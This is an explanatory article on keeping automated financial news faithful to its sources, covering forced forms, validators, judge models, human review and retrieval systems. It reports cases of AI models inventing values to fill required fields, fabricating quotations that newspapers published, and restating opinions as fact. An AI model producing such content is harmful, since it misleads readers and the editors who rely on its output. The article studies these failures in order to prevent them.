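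The Claude models often did not fill in the form as given. In all 40 trials on the social posts, Haiku, the smallest, instead explained why it couldn't fill the fields honestly. Opus, the largest, refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet, which is between them in size, filled the form with invented details 90% of the time. On the support tickets, none of the three invented anything. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, and Opus returned its own small form, with one field giving the status as "insufficient data" and another giving the reason. When the tickets included a transcript, these three models and GPT-5.5 filled every field correctly, so general caution does not explain the refusals.

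Breaking the form is honest, but software expecting JSON would treat a paragraph of prose as a failure. Opus's version is easier to handle because a program can read the status and send the article to an editor. It is also unclear whether the models could still refuse in these ways under constrained decoding. Usman tested constrained decoding only on open models and accessed the Claude models through a program that let them ignore the form. Anthropic lets a refusal override an enforced schema when the model declines for safety reasons, but a missing explanation for a share price move is unlikely to count as a safety reason.

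### From posts and tickets to news

No comparable test on news articles seems to exist. Usman expects medical records and incident reports to show the same pattern but has not tested them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

The basic problem certainly carries over to financial news, because it follows from the form and the record alone. If a closed list contains no value that the record supports, a model must either invent a value or break the form, whether the subject is a support ticket or Harlow's shares. How often models will invent is much harder to predict. Sonnet did so in 90% of trials with social posts and never with support tickets. Usman suggests that training may have discouraged it from attributing unsupported views to a single customer, but not from describing the mood of a crowd. If so, the risk extends to financial news, where a sentence such as "Investors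 were worried about growth" describes a crowd's mood.

Most news sections are free text, however, where the evidence is more encouraging. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. One question asked whether an overseas degree qualified for a course, what English score the applicant needed and whether a 70% average was enough. Writing an article with three fixed sections is a similar task. When answering in prose, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. After Mohammadi told them to use only the material and to say when it did not cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. With Usman's required form, the same kind of instruction had no effect on some models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

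The remaining errors were mostly overstatements. For example, one answer was a flat "no" when the material said only that many job sites prohibit bots. A stronger model acting as judge found an added or overstated claim in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. In a Harlow report, a similar error might turn "some analysts cited the outlook" into "shares fell on the outlook".

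Doctors' notes also have fixed sections. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a system that writes them from recorded consultations, with a separate query for each standard section: the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. Its developers think this probably improved grounding. A newsroom could likewise search its sources separately for each section of an article, and an empty search would show that the section had no support.

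The problem is probably worse in news than in PhantomFill, because a news record usually contains something that looks like an answer. Usman's inputs contained nothing about the replies, so a careful model could easily tell that the answer was missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with a form that let them choose between "answer" and "abstain". According to Mohammadi, telling them to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. If Harlow's record included the soup recall, a model might choose `company_news` over an escape value, though nothing in the record would connect the recall to the share price.

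### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to add an escape value to every required field. For Harlow, `reason_for_share_move` would accept a fifth entry, `insufficient_evidence`, for when the record supports none of the other four. The system could then always produce a valid form that is faithful to the record.

An explicit escape value seems to work better than merely allowing an empty answer. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, asked GPT-5 for evidence that a seventh-century letter on government advocated a parliament with two chambers. The letter contains none. The table shows the average number of pieces of "evidence" the model supplied over 50 runs:

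| Number requested | No escape offered | Prompt also offered "There is no evidence for that!" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |
| 0 to 10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |

The model gave about five irrelevant items even when it was allowed to give zero. When it was offered the escape option, it gave none in 99 of 100 runs.

But escape values don't work with every model. Six of the open models still invented a reaction every time on the form with escape values, so a newsroom has to test its own model before relying on them. Usman suggests using software to flag every required closed list without an escape value, and says this would have caught every case of 100% fabrication in the study, but it would have missed these six.

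An escape value also lets a model leave out facts that the record contains. Llama 3.1 8B withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material covered when given Mohammadi's instruction. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, therefore counts invented and omitted values separately. Somebody also has to decide what readers see when the model uses the escape value, since few would want a section containing only "insufficient evidence".

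Another remedy is to let the model skip sections by making them optional. Google treats fields as optional unless the developer marks them as required. In an example from its guide, a model fills in a week's weather from a short text. The text gives no wind speed for Tuesday, which is a required field, and the model enters `null`. Monday's humidity is also missing, but that field is optional and the model omits it. However, a model can also skip a section that the record supports, so the newsroom gives up the completeness it wanted from the form.

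OpenAI and Anthropic also limit optional fields. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so a developer can only imitate an optional field by allowing `null`. Anthropic permits at most 24 optional fields and 16 that accept more than one type of value, such as text or `null`. It also moves optional fields after the required ones, so an optional `reason_for_share_move` would come after `what_next`. Anthropic advises developers to make fields required where possible, because each optional field makes the grammar larger. This keeps the software fast but is bad advice for a field that may have no answer. A developer can avoid these limits by adding `insufficient_evidence` to a closed list of text values.

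A newsroom can also use software, instead of the model, to decide which sections to include. The newsroom lists the record fields each section needs, and before the model writes anything, the software drops any section whose fields are empty. The reason section might need a named source and the reason that source gave. Harlow's record has neither, so its article would have no reason section. This is the most reliable of the remedies, and it works equally well with small open models.

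Someone has to list the fields each section requires. This is easy for a section on revenue, but `why_it_matters` has no obvious field, so software would either always drop it or let it through without support. Three optional sections also make eight possible forms, and software has to compile a new grammar for each one, which slows down the first article that uses it. Readers who expect "Why it matters" in every story will sometimes not find it.

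Finally, software can ask a person for the missing facts. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes a system that drafts a medical note from a consultation, then asks the clinician the one question that would most improve it. If a core section is missing, the question is broad. The model is instructed not to invent drug names or test values, and it may ask nothing if the note is adequate. For Harlow, the system might ask a reporter, "Has anyone at the company or any analyst explained the fall in the shares?" The answer could fill the section with an attributed cause. But if an agency published 3,000 automated stories a quarter, as the Associated Press did in 2015, spending five minutes on one question per story would take 250 hours of reporters' time each quarter.

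## Checking the draft against its sources

Even when software drops every section the record can't support, the model can still make mistakes in the rest of the article. A newsroom can catch some of them with a validator, which is software that compares a draft with its sources and then accepts or rejects it. The simplest validators check whether numbers or quotations in the draft exactly match those in the sources. A second language model can also judge whether the sources support each sentence, and a person can check the draft before publication.

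### Code computes, the model writes, code checks

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about companies. Python code calculates every figure and stores the results as short notes, each with an identifier. One note gives a quarter's revenue as $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from $6.60 billion in the quarter before. Mistral-7B, an openly available model from 2023, then writes an answer from the notes and from passages of company filings. The prompt requires it to use only these facts, cite their identifiers, copy numbers exactly, write three to six sentences and give no investment advice.

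The validator applies two conditions. If *N* is the set of notes, *P* the set of passages and *d* the draft, the draft is valid when

CitedIDs(*d*) ⊆ IDs(*N* ∪ *P*) and Numbers(*d*) ⊆ Numbers(*N*),

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The first condition rejects a draft that cites a note or passage that doesn't exist. The second rejects a draft containing any number that is not in a note. Numbers in the passages don't count, so if a passage mentioned a recall of 12,000 cans, the model couldn't repeat the figure unless code had also put it in a note.

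The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a draft from the notes, the passages and the conversation so far.
2. If the draft is valid, the user sees it.
3. If not, the software sends the same prompt again and the model writes a second draft.
4. If the second draft is valid, the user sees it.
5. If not, the software discards it and fills in a template from the notes.

The second prompt doesn't mention what was wrong with the first draft, so the retry helps only if the model happens to write something different. The template ensures the user always gets an answer. Its numbers also come from the notes, so every number this procedure shows the user comes from code.

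Rajpurohit and colleagues tested whether the calculations needed code by giving language models up to 100 problems of eight types, such as growth rates and profit margins. Mistral-7B got 29 of 100 right. It failed every problem on quarterly growth, yearly growth and gross margin, in one case reporting a 9.44% fall as a 6.83% rise. A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, got 72 right. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, solved 49 of the 50 problems it received. Python got all 100 right, but a perfect score was guaranteed because the answer key was also computed in Python.

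Even GPT-5's error rate of 2% would put about 60 wrong figures into 3,000 earnings stories with one calculation each. Later models may well do better, but code is exact and costs almost nothing to run. However, code will apply a wrong formula every time, like the growth formula that fails when a company moves from a loss to a profit.

### The right numbers for the wrong company

On 6 November 2026, Rajpurohit and colleagues asked the full prototype two questions. The first was how the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. The prototype's connection to real filings was unfinished, so it loaded a sample file with figures for AMD, a rival chip maker. The answer presented AMD's sample revenue of $7.10 billion, up 7.6%, as NVIDIA's and did not mention margins.

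The second question was about the tone and outlook of the latest annual report from Alphabet, Google's parent company. The software reused the AMD data it had stored for the first question and again reported AMD's revenue figures, this time as Alphabet's.

The validator accepted both answers on the first attempt. Every number was in a note and every cited item existed. The only warning was a "SAMPLE DATA" label on a chart. The interface also showed a confidence of 0.87, but this measured only whether the software had sent the question to the right set of programs.

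A note has a company, a period, a measure and a value. The validator compared only the value. It never tested whether the note belonged to the company in the question, or whether the draft used the value for the right measure. Suppose that code has put the numbers 412, 380, 8.4, 405 and 6 into notes about Harlow, and that every draft cites an existing note. The same two conditions would give these results:

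| Draft | Validator | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose 8.4% to $412 million. | Accepts | Yes |
| Revenue rose 8.9% to $412 million. | Rejects | No |
| Revenue fell 8.4% to $412 million. | Accepts | No, it rose |
| Revenue rose 6% to $405 million. | Accepts | No, these are the share price fall and the forecast |
| Shares fell 6% because growth disappointed investors. | Accepts | Unsupported |
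| Revenue was $0.41 billion. | Rejects | Yes |

Citations had a similar problem. Both real answers cited a passage that did not contain the statement it was meant to support. The statements came from other passages in the sample file. The validator missed the errors because it checked only that the cited passage existed.

Rajpurohit and colleagues propose several fixes they have not yet tested. The software would compare each note's stock ticker with the company in the question, check that each cited passage supports its sentence, and reuse stored data only for the same company, period and filing. The ticker check is easy because both items are labels. Checking the measure is harder because the software must infer from the wording that a draft presents $405 million as revenue. Field references make this easier because the model names the field as it writes, but the words around the reference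 can still be wrong.

### Shared and independent evidence

A validator that compared all four parts of a note would still accept a wrong value in the note itself. If Harlow's data supplier types 421 instead of 412, the model writes $421 million, the validator finds 421 in the record, and the newspaper publishes the mistake. The record is shared evidence because the model and the validator both rely on it. Harlow's own results statement, fetched separately from the company's website, would be independent evidence and would expose the error.

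Rajpurohit and colleagues measured the difference with 60 questions about American company filings. Each question came with a passage containing the figure needed for the answer. The researchers raised or lowered that figure by 18% or 27% and left the rest of the passage unchanged. Mistral-7B answered from the altered passage, and they checked its answers in two ways. The shared check accepted an answer if its figure appeared in the altered passage, while the independent check accepted it only if the figure appeared in the original. They repeated the test on 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons step by step before answering.

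| | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original passage | 50% | 35% |
| Accuracy with the altered passage | 0% | 3% |
| Caught by the shared check | 35% | 68% |
| Caught by the independent check | 77% | 90% |

The shared check could catch an answer only if the answer's figure was missing from the altered passage, meaning the model had made a further mistake of its own. DeepSeek-R1-8B probably made more of these mistakes, which would explain its higher rate. When a model copied the altered figure correctly, the shared check passed the answer. The independent check caught everything the shared check caught, plus 25 more of Mistral-7B's answers and 9 more of DeepSeek-R1-8B's.

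The rates for the independent check are upper limits, because it always had the correct passage and a newsroom might not. Neither check could detect a wrong choice among correct figures. With the original passages, half of Mistral-7B's answers were wrong, and neither check caught any of them. Rajpurohit and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of extracting figures from raw tables.

Asking the model the same question several times did not replace checking a second source. When Mistral-7B answered five times from the original passages, its answers agreed with one another 55% of the time and accuracy was 50%. When the passages were altered to contain a wrong number, agreement was 59% and accuracy fell to zero. The answers still agreed because the model had read the same wrong number each time.

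For American companies, the independent source could be the filing itself or the machine-readable figures that come with it. A newsroom that wrote its article from that source would still need a second one, because checking the article against the same source would miss any errors in it. With two sources, software that finds 412 in one and 421 in the other can hold the article back without knowing which is right. This doesn't work if one source copied the other, so two data suppliers that take their figures from the same feed count as one.

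### Exact matching

Software can match anything with a fixed form, such as numbers, dates and quotations. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, divide invented quantities into three levels by how hard they are to detect:

- Software can find a sum of money such as "USD 1.3 billion" by searching for a currency and a number. If the source contains no sums of money, the figure must be invented.
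- To judge "growth of 11%", software has to compare the number with the source.
- "Maintained stable debt levels" makes a claim about quantity without giving a number, so a checker has to understand what it means.

FinVeriQA's validator would reject an invented figure in either of the first two examples, but it would accept the claim about debt.

Li and Liu had three versions of Mistral-7B summarise 240 financial texts. The original version included an invented sum of money in 5.4% of its summaries. Further training on financial writing raised the rate to 82.5%, and adding financial questions and arithmetic to the training raised it above 90%, even though the arithmetic was meant to improve the model's handling of numbers. The retrained versions had learned certain figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", and inserted them into summaries of unrelated texts. A newsroom that trained a model on its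 old earnings stories could have the same problem.

A number check would catch most of these errors, such as the $3.3 billion figure, which isn't in Harlow's record. Claims without numbers, like the one about stable debt, would all pass it, though they were much less common in the retrained models' summaries, at about 4% and 13%.

Exact matching also rejects some correct sentences, such as "Revenue was $0.41 billion" when checked against the Harlow table. The newsroom can add rules for units and rounding, as the World Bank's proposal for verified numbers does. Each rule makes the validator slightly more permissive, and someone has to decide how much rounding is acceptable.

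Quotations are another good use for exact matching. Fjell-Ljom, a local newspaper in the Norwegian mountain town of Røros, has tried AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026) reports that a model summarizing the minutes of a meeting repeatedly added quotations, though the minutes contained none. The content of the quotations was not exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. Fjell-Ljom reduced the problem by having the model check the quotations in its own answer.

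A plain text search would be more reliable, because it would flag every quotation that isn't in the source word for word. This would fit Fjell-Ljom's policy of using fixed rules instead of generative AI wherever rules can do the job. Someone would still have to check that the article names the right speaker, because a search can't establish that. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that quotations are also what AI most often gets wrong at a Cleveland newsroom where it writes articles from reporters' material.

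### A second model as judge

A language model can compare a sentence with its source even when they use different words. This makes it suitable for errors that leave the numbers and quotations intact. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, use a list of ten kinds of error in financial summaries. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of error | Source | Faulty summary |
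|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Tilbrook recalled a soup. | Orrin recalled a soup. |
| Wrong number | Revenue was $412 million. | Revenue was $421 million. |
| Reversed negation | Harlow did not cut its outlook. | Harlow cut its outlook. |
| Wrong time | Orrin closed a plant before the recall. | Orrin closed a plant after the recall. |
| Invented cause | Harlow published its results. Its shares fell 6%. | Harlow's results sent its shares down 6%. |
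| Unsupported inference | Revenue rose 8.4%. | Harlow is taking customers from its rivals. |
| Invented detail | Tilbrook recalled a soup. | Tilbrook recalled 12,000 cans of soup. |
| Merged claims | Harlow hired staff in Leeds and opened a factory in York. | Harlow hired staff and opened a factory in York. |
| Lost qualifier | Harlow may sell Tilbrook. | Harlow will sell Tilbrook. |
| Overgeneralisation | Soup sales rose 12% in Scotland. | Soup sales rose 12%. |

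A validator that compared only numbers would reject just two of these summaries, those with the wrong revenue and the 12,000 cans.

Pawar and colleagues at the American bank BNY had a language model write 200 fictional financial texts, most designed to induce one of the ten errors in a summary. To test for invented causes, the text put two events side by side and avoided words such as "because" and "therefore". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judged each summary twice against the source text and a list of its facts. A summary counted as wrong if GPT-4.1 found an error either time, a rule that misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms.

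Pawar and colleagues used these judgements only as the answer key for another test, and they report no results by kind of error. It is therefore unknown how often the summaries contained an invented cause, or how often GPT-4.1 noticed one.

The test covered 13 ways of spotting wrong summaries without looking at the source. Most relied on the writing model's uncertainty, measured by comparing ten versions of each summary or by using the probabilities of its words. The methods worked poorly on the financial summaries. Given one wrong summary and one correct one, the best method identified the wrong one between 52% and 75% of the time, depending on which model had written them, compared with 50% for guessing.

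In 99% of the cases where the model got the summary wrong, the software treated all ten versions as having the same meaning. The comparison may be too coarse for this task, since changing one number hardly alters the meaning of a paragraph. But the result fits the FinVeriQA experiment, in which repeated answers agreed on a wrong figure. A judge checking news written from a record should have that record to compare it with.

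*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports results by kind of error, though for answers to questions about company filings, not summaries. One model created wrong answers of nine kinds, and a separate check confirmed that they were wrong. The table shows how often a judge model failed to flag six of those kinds.

| Kind of error | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|
| Wrong or invented regulation | 5.3% |
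| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong entity | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 38.2% |

The judge did well on numbers, which code can also check, but much worse on inferences and reasoning, where code can't help. None of the nine kinds of error is specifically an invented cause, though unsupported inference and faulty reasoning are probably the closest. A judge of this quality might therefore miss a quarter or more of invented causes, which models often produce when a record gives no reason for an event.

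The judge was also more likely to miss large departures from the correct answer than small ones. The length of the source made no difference. An editor therefore can't assume that a judge model will catch the worst inventions.

Chen and colleagues then rewrote the judge's instructions so that it checked whether an answer was wrong before naming the kind of error. Its accuracy rose from 80.2% to 95.6%. However, the new instructions refer to the correct answer as well as the source, and a newsroom has no correct answer to supply. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure here, because about 89% of the test answers were wrong, so a judge that flagged every answer would have scored about 89%.

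A second model doesn't provide independent evidence if it reads the same record as the first. Even a perfect judge would approve "Revenue was $421 million" if it checked the sentence against Harlow's record, which contains the mistyped 421.

### People

VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses both a second model and people to check a model's suggestions. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, reports that the paper publishes about 200 new articles a day, and that a model proposes their headlines and search terms, among other things. The model does not write the articles. The second model checks the suggestions first, so people don't spend time on those it rejects. The journalist then checks what is left, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms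 that use the system, but this rate doesn't show how many rejections were justified or how many faults got through.

Trattner also asked how long such checks take. At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, AI writes a short version of each finished article. An editor there estimated that the reporter takes between a few seconds and two minutes to check it, and an editor takes another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Nobody measured these times. About one version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing point, and "almost never" for a hallucination. Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, discloses that Bergens Tidende and Schibsted Media, which owns VG, help fund the research centre he directs.

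The check is quick because the reporter already knows the story. No reporter has that knowledge for an automated article about Harlow, so an editor who has never seen Harlow's results must open the record, find each figure and work out what it means before judging the sentence. Trattner contrasts Bergens Tidende with offices where people check AI-generated work they did not do themselves. In one survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved, by the employees' own estimates. Many of the documents were probably longer than a news summary.

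People also check less carefully as the amount of text grows. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Nearly all still treated human oversight as their main safeguard, but many said it was under strain. Scroll, an Indian news site, limited how much AI-assisted work its staff have to check because reviewing it caused so much fatigue.

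Besides getting tired, people checking a draft may trust the AI too much. The Reuters Institute cites three studies by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, with 1,372 participants in total, in which people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Using AI also made them more confident. Better checking tools may not solve this, since the links to fields in the SymGen experiment saved people time without helping them find more errors.

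The law can give publishers a reason to have a person review AI-generated text, but it doesn't ensure that the review is careful. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who worked on the code of practice for these rules, has doubts about how the exemption will work in practice and told the Reuters Institute that it is very easy not to open the snippets behind a citation. A reviewer who approved Harlow's article without opening the record might satisfy the rule and still miss every error in the article.

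Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, suggests also looking for patterns across many outputs. An editor reading one report might find "Shares fell on concerns about the outlook" plausible. If the same phrase appeared in 300 of 500 reports, the editor would have good reason to suspect that the model was using it whenever it had no explanation.

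## Source documents, attribution and characterisation

A full report on Harlow would need more than figures. It might quote the chief executive, cite a warning in the annual report and draw on a local newspaper's account of the soup recall. These sources are prose, so software can't copy a value from a named field. It has to find the right documents, pick out what matters and keep track of who said what.

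Many systems ground their text in source documents with retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a collection for documents related to a request and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes from them.

### From a search to an article

Lin and Tsai (2025), in *ScoreRAG*, built such a system for Chinese-language news, using 2.31 million articles from January 2018 to June 2024. Software first cuts every article into overlapping pieces and converts each piece into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user enters a request, the software converts that too and measures its distance from every piece:

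*d* = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)², summed over all 1,024 positions,

where *x* is the embedding of the request and *y* that of the piece. The system then works in five steps:

1. The software finds the nearest pieces, for example the nearest four.
2. It fetches the whole article that each piece came from, because a piece on its own may lack context.
3. Llama 3.1 8B looks at each article's date, title and summary and scores its relevance to the request from 0 to 100. It does this three times. The software averages the scores and drops any article below 20.
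4. The model summarises the remaining articles, in more detail for those with higher scores.
5. A model writes the report from the summaries. Its instructions require a formal news style, exact dates instead of phrases like "last month", and a reference number for each source.

For a request about Harlow's results, the middle steps might go like this:

| Document | Three scores | Average | What the summary must contain |
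|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow's results statement | 95, 92, 98 | 95 | Facts, figures, quotations, background and impact |
| Newspaper report on the recall | 65, 55, 60 | 60 | Facts, figures, quotations and brief background |
| Article on a rival's results | 30, 45, 30 | 35 | Core facts and the most important figures |
| Tomato soup recipe | 5, 10, 0 | 5 | Nothing, because the software drops it |

Lin and Tsai call this a consistency score, but it measures only relevance, so an article repeating a false rumour about Harlow's results could score 95. The threshold is also low enough that the article about the rival reaches the writing model with a score of 35, although the scoring instructions define anything under 50 as "not relevant".

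The writing model receives only the summaries, so it repeats any mistake in them and attaches a reference number that leads to a real article. The most detailed summaries must also include an assessment of the news's impact. If the article contains none, the model that writes the summary still has to supply one, as with any required field that has no answer.

The evaluation compared ScoreRAG with a baseline model that received no documents. A language model rated 50 articles, giving ScoreRAG an average of 4.64 out of 5 and the baseline 4.34. Two journalists, who each read ten articles, gave ScoreRAG 3.83 and the baseline 3.08. Accuracy and informativeness each made up 35% of the total score, coherence 20% and professionalism 10%.

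These results show that documents help, but not that the scoring, filtering or graded summaries do, because no system in the test received the same articles without those steps. Lin and Tsai also report no count of errors and no check that the cited articles supported the sentences citing them. A report had to include causes and effects to get full marks for informativeness, so one that rightly left out an unknown cause could lose points.

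Choosing the documents well seems to matter. Juárez Gambino, García Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Approach to Automated News Generation Using Large Language Models*, generated articles about 20 events, using reports from three Mexican newspapers. The model tended to invent details when given only a place, a date and keywords. When it was given every report the search returned, its articles often contained inconsistencies, probably because the reports differed or covered loosely related events. The articles were accurate and coherent when a person chose the reports. The researchers give no error counts for this comparison.

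In a separate test of writing, the best model, GPT-4o-mini, included inaccurate information in 4 of 20 articles, despite an instruction not to invent anything. The number of articles with unsupported statements was probably higher. In one source, the lawyer for Diego Maradona's heirs said only that they would sue to stop the auction of his 1986 World Cup trophy. The model added that the auction had "generated significant interest in the market" and that the heirs thought the trophy should stay in the family. Both additions may be true, but the source doesn't support them. Juárez Gambino and colleagues counted this article as a success because their criteria rewarded additional information.

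### Five questions about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, set up a test closer to a reporter's work. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning the video app TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They then asked five questions, which ranged from broad to very specific:

- What are the main arguments for a ban?
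- What do the five most comprehensive documents discuss?
- What did the court cases argue about executive orders and the threat to the nation?
- How do a Supreme Court ruling and a Washington Post article on the case compare?
- What are the arguments for a ban in that ruling, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers?

Three tools answered from sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, though ChatGPT accepted at most 100. ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM searched the documents for relevant passages, and NotebookLM also cited those passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro received whole documents in its prompt, which came to about 923,000 tokens for the full set.

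One researcher checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30%). The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Faulty responses usually contained more than one hallucination, with an average of four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. In one of the most serious hallucinations, ChatGPT presented a ban as an answer to Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

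Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower rate of faulty answers and conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. The test is too small to establish this. Three more faulty answers from NotebookLM would have closed most of the gap, and the tools differed in their models as well as in how they handled documents. All three products have also changed since the summer of 2025.

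The kinds of error are more informative than the rates. The tools fabricated several quotations, but they rarely invented names or numbers. Mostly they restated somebody's opinion as fact, or made unsupported remarks about a document's purpose or audience. Invented examples for Harlow might look like this:

| Error | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Lost attribution | An analyst at Corven Bank said Harlow's growth was unsustainable. | Harlow's growth is unsustainable. |
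| Remark about the document | Harlow's results statement gave revenue of $412 million. | In a statement meant to reassure shareholders, Harlow reported revenue of $412 million. |

### Keeping the speaker

The source supports the sentence about what the analyst said, but not the claim about Harlow's growth. Without the analyst's name or employer, readers can't judge how far to trust the opinion. Adding a hedge doesn't solve this. The tools in the TikTok test, for example, sometimes wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without saying who saw it that way.

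This error is hard for a validator to catch because the output contains no new number and nearly all its words are in the source. A citation does not solve the problem, since "(Reference 2)" identifies the document but not the person in it who held the opinion.

Each extra stage in a system is another point where attribution can be lost. In ScoreRAG, the summary of a low-scoring article needs only core facts and figures. If the summary presented an analyst's opinion as one of those facts, the writing model would receive no indication that it came from an analyst.

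Sourcing is a weakness of news chatbots generally. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

One remedy is to use field references for opinions as well as numbers. Each opinion would be stored as a record with the speaker, role, exact words, date and source document, and `{statement_1}` would become "An analyst at Corven Bank called Harlow's growth 'unsustainable'". Every opinion inserted this way would be attributed. However, the prose would be stiffer, someone would have to check the stored statements, and the model could still repeat the opinion elsewhere in its own words.

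Remarks about a document need a different check. The phrase "meant to reassure shareholders" attributes a motive to Harlow, which could be unfair as well as unsupported. Software could flag phrases such as "meant to", "aimed at" and "written for", and an editor could delete them unless the document states its purpose.

### Errors that newspapers published

McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, has a tool that rewrites its journalists' own stories for different audiences. The company told staff that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it for an article on sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The original reporters had reviewed the article and missed the mistake, and the newspaper later removed the line without a correction.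 A McClatchy executive gave a milder account, saying that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from.

The system was grounded in an unusually good source, the newspaper's own original story. Every detail in the faulty sentence could have come from that story and still have been attached to the wrong woman. This is more likely with anonymous sources, because the text has no names to tell them apart.

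In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that a software developer had never said or written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports one author's explanation that he was ill and rushing, and had accidentally quoted ChatGPT's paraphrase of the developer's blog instead of the blog itself. By that account, ChatGPT was working from a real document and its paraphrase may have been faithful, but presenting it as a direct quotation was false. Checking the quotations for an exact match in the blog would have caught the error.

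The New York Times made a similar error that spring about Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. According to an editors' note reproduced by Willison (2026), a remark in an article was an AI-generated summary of his views that the AI had presented as a quotation. The note doesn't identify the tool's source material, so it is unclear whether the tool was grounded. The false quotation stayed online from 14 April to 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

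### Strong, surprising and pivotal

A characterisation is a judgement added to the facts. A practical test for a word is whether two editors who agree on every fact in the sources could still disagree about using it. For example, editors who agree that 412 is more than 405 could still disagree about whether Harlow had a strong quarter.

A newsroom can settle some of these disagreements with a rule. Suppose Harlow's newspaper keeps its earlier definition of "strong" and allows "surprise" only when revenue is more than 5% above the average forecast:

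| Phrase | Rule | Harlow |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong quarter" | Growth above 5% and revenue above forecast | Allowed: 8.4% growth, and 412 against 405 |
| "Surprise" | Revenue more than 5% above forecast | Not allowed: 1.7% above |
| "Pivotal quarter" | None that the record can satisfy | Not allowed |

Harlow's revenue would have had to exceed $425.25 million to count as a surprise. A fixed threshold is crude because it ignores the range of forecasts. Revenue of $412 million would have been higher than any analyst expected if the forecasts had ranged from $400 million to $410 million, but would have surprised few analysts if they had ranged from $380 million to $430 million. A better rule might require revenue to beat the highest forecast, but the record would need a field for that forecast. Either rule, like "beat expectations", covers only analysts' forecasts, not what investors hoped for.

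"Pivotal" is different because a quarter is pivotal if the company's later course depended on it, and Harlow's record ends with that quarter. Even with later figures, an editor would have to judge how the company would have done if the quarter had gone differently. Sport is a partial exception, because a newsroom with a model that estimates each team's chance of winning could call a basket pivotal if it changed that chance by more than 20 percentage points. The play-by-play data behind the basketball reports discussed earlier contained no such estimate.

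Verbs can also be characterisations. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, cite the example of calling a steady increase a "surge". They also warn against words such as "significant" and "better" when the writer doesn't give the basis of comparison. A newsroom could reserve "surged" for growth above 20%, or have the software always write "rose".

If no rule fits, the writer can attribute the judgement to a source, as in "Harlow's chief executive called it a pivotal quarter", copying the description from the results statement if it contains those words. But companies tend to describe their own results favourably, and the results statement is usually the document most relevant to the story. If the attribution is later dropped, the newspaper presents the company's praise as its own judgement.

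### Accurate sentences that mislead

A report with no errors or characterisations can still mislead readers. Fu and colleagues classified the faults in 700 claims, charts and articles that used data. The sample was made up of 300 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or partly true, 200 examples from earlier research and 200 from three websites that dispute the scientific consensus on climate or vaccines. It therefore can't show how common the faults are in ordinary news.

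Of the fact-checked claims, 35.0% contained a wrong or misdescribed number and 15.0% involved selective use of evidence. Number errors were less common in the websites' examples, but selective use of evidence was more common, at 24.4%.

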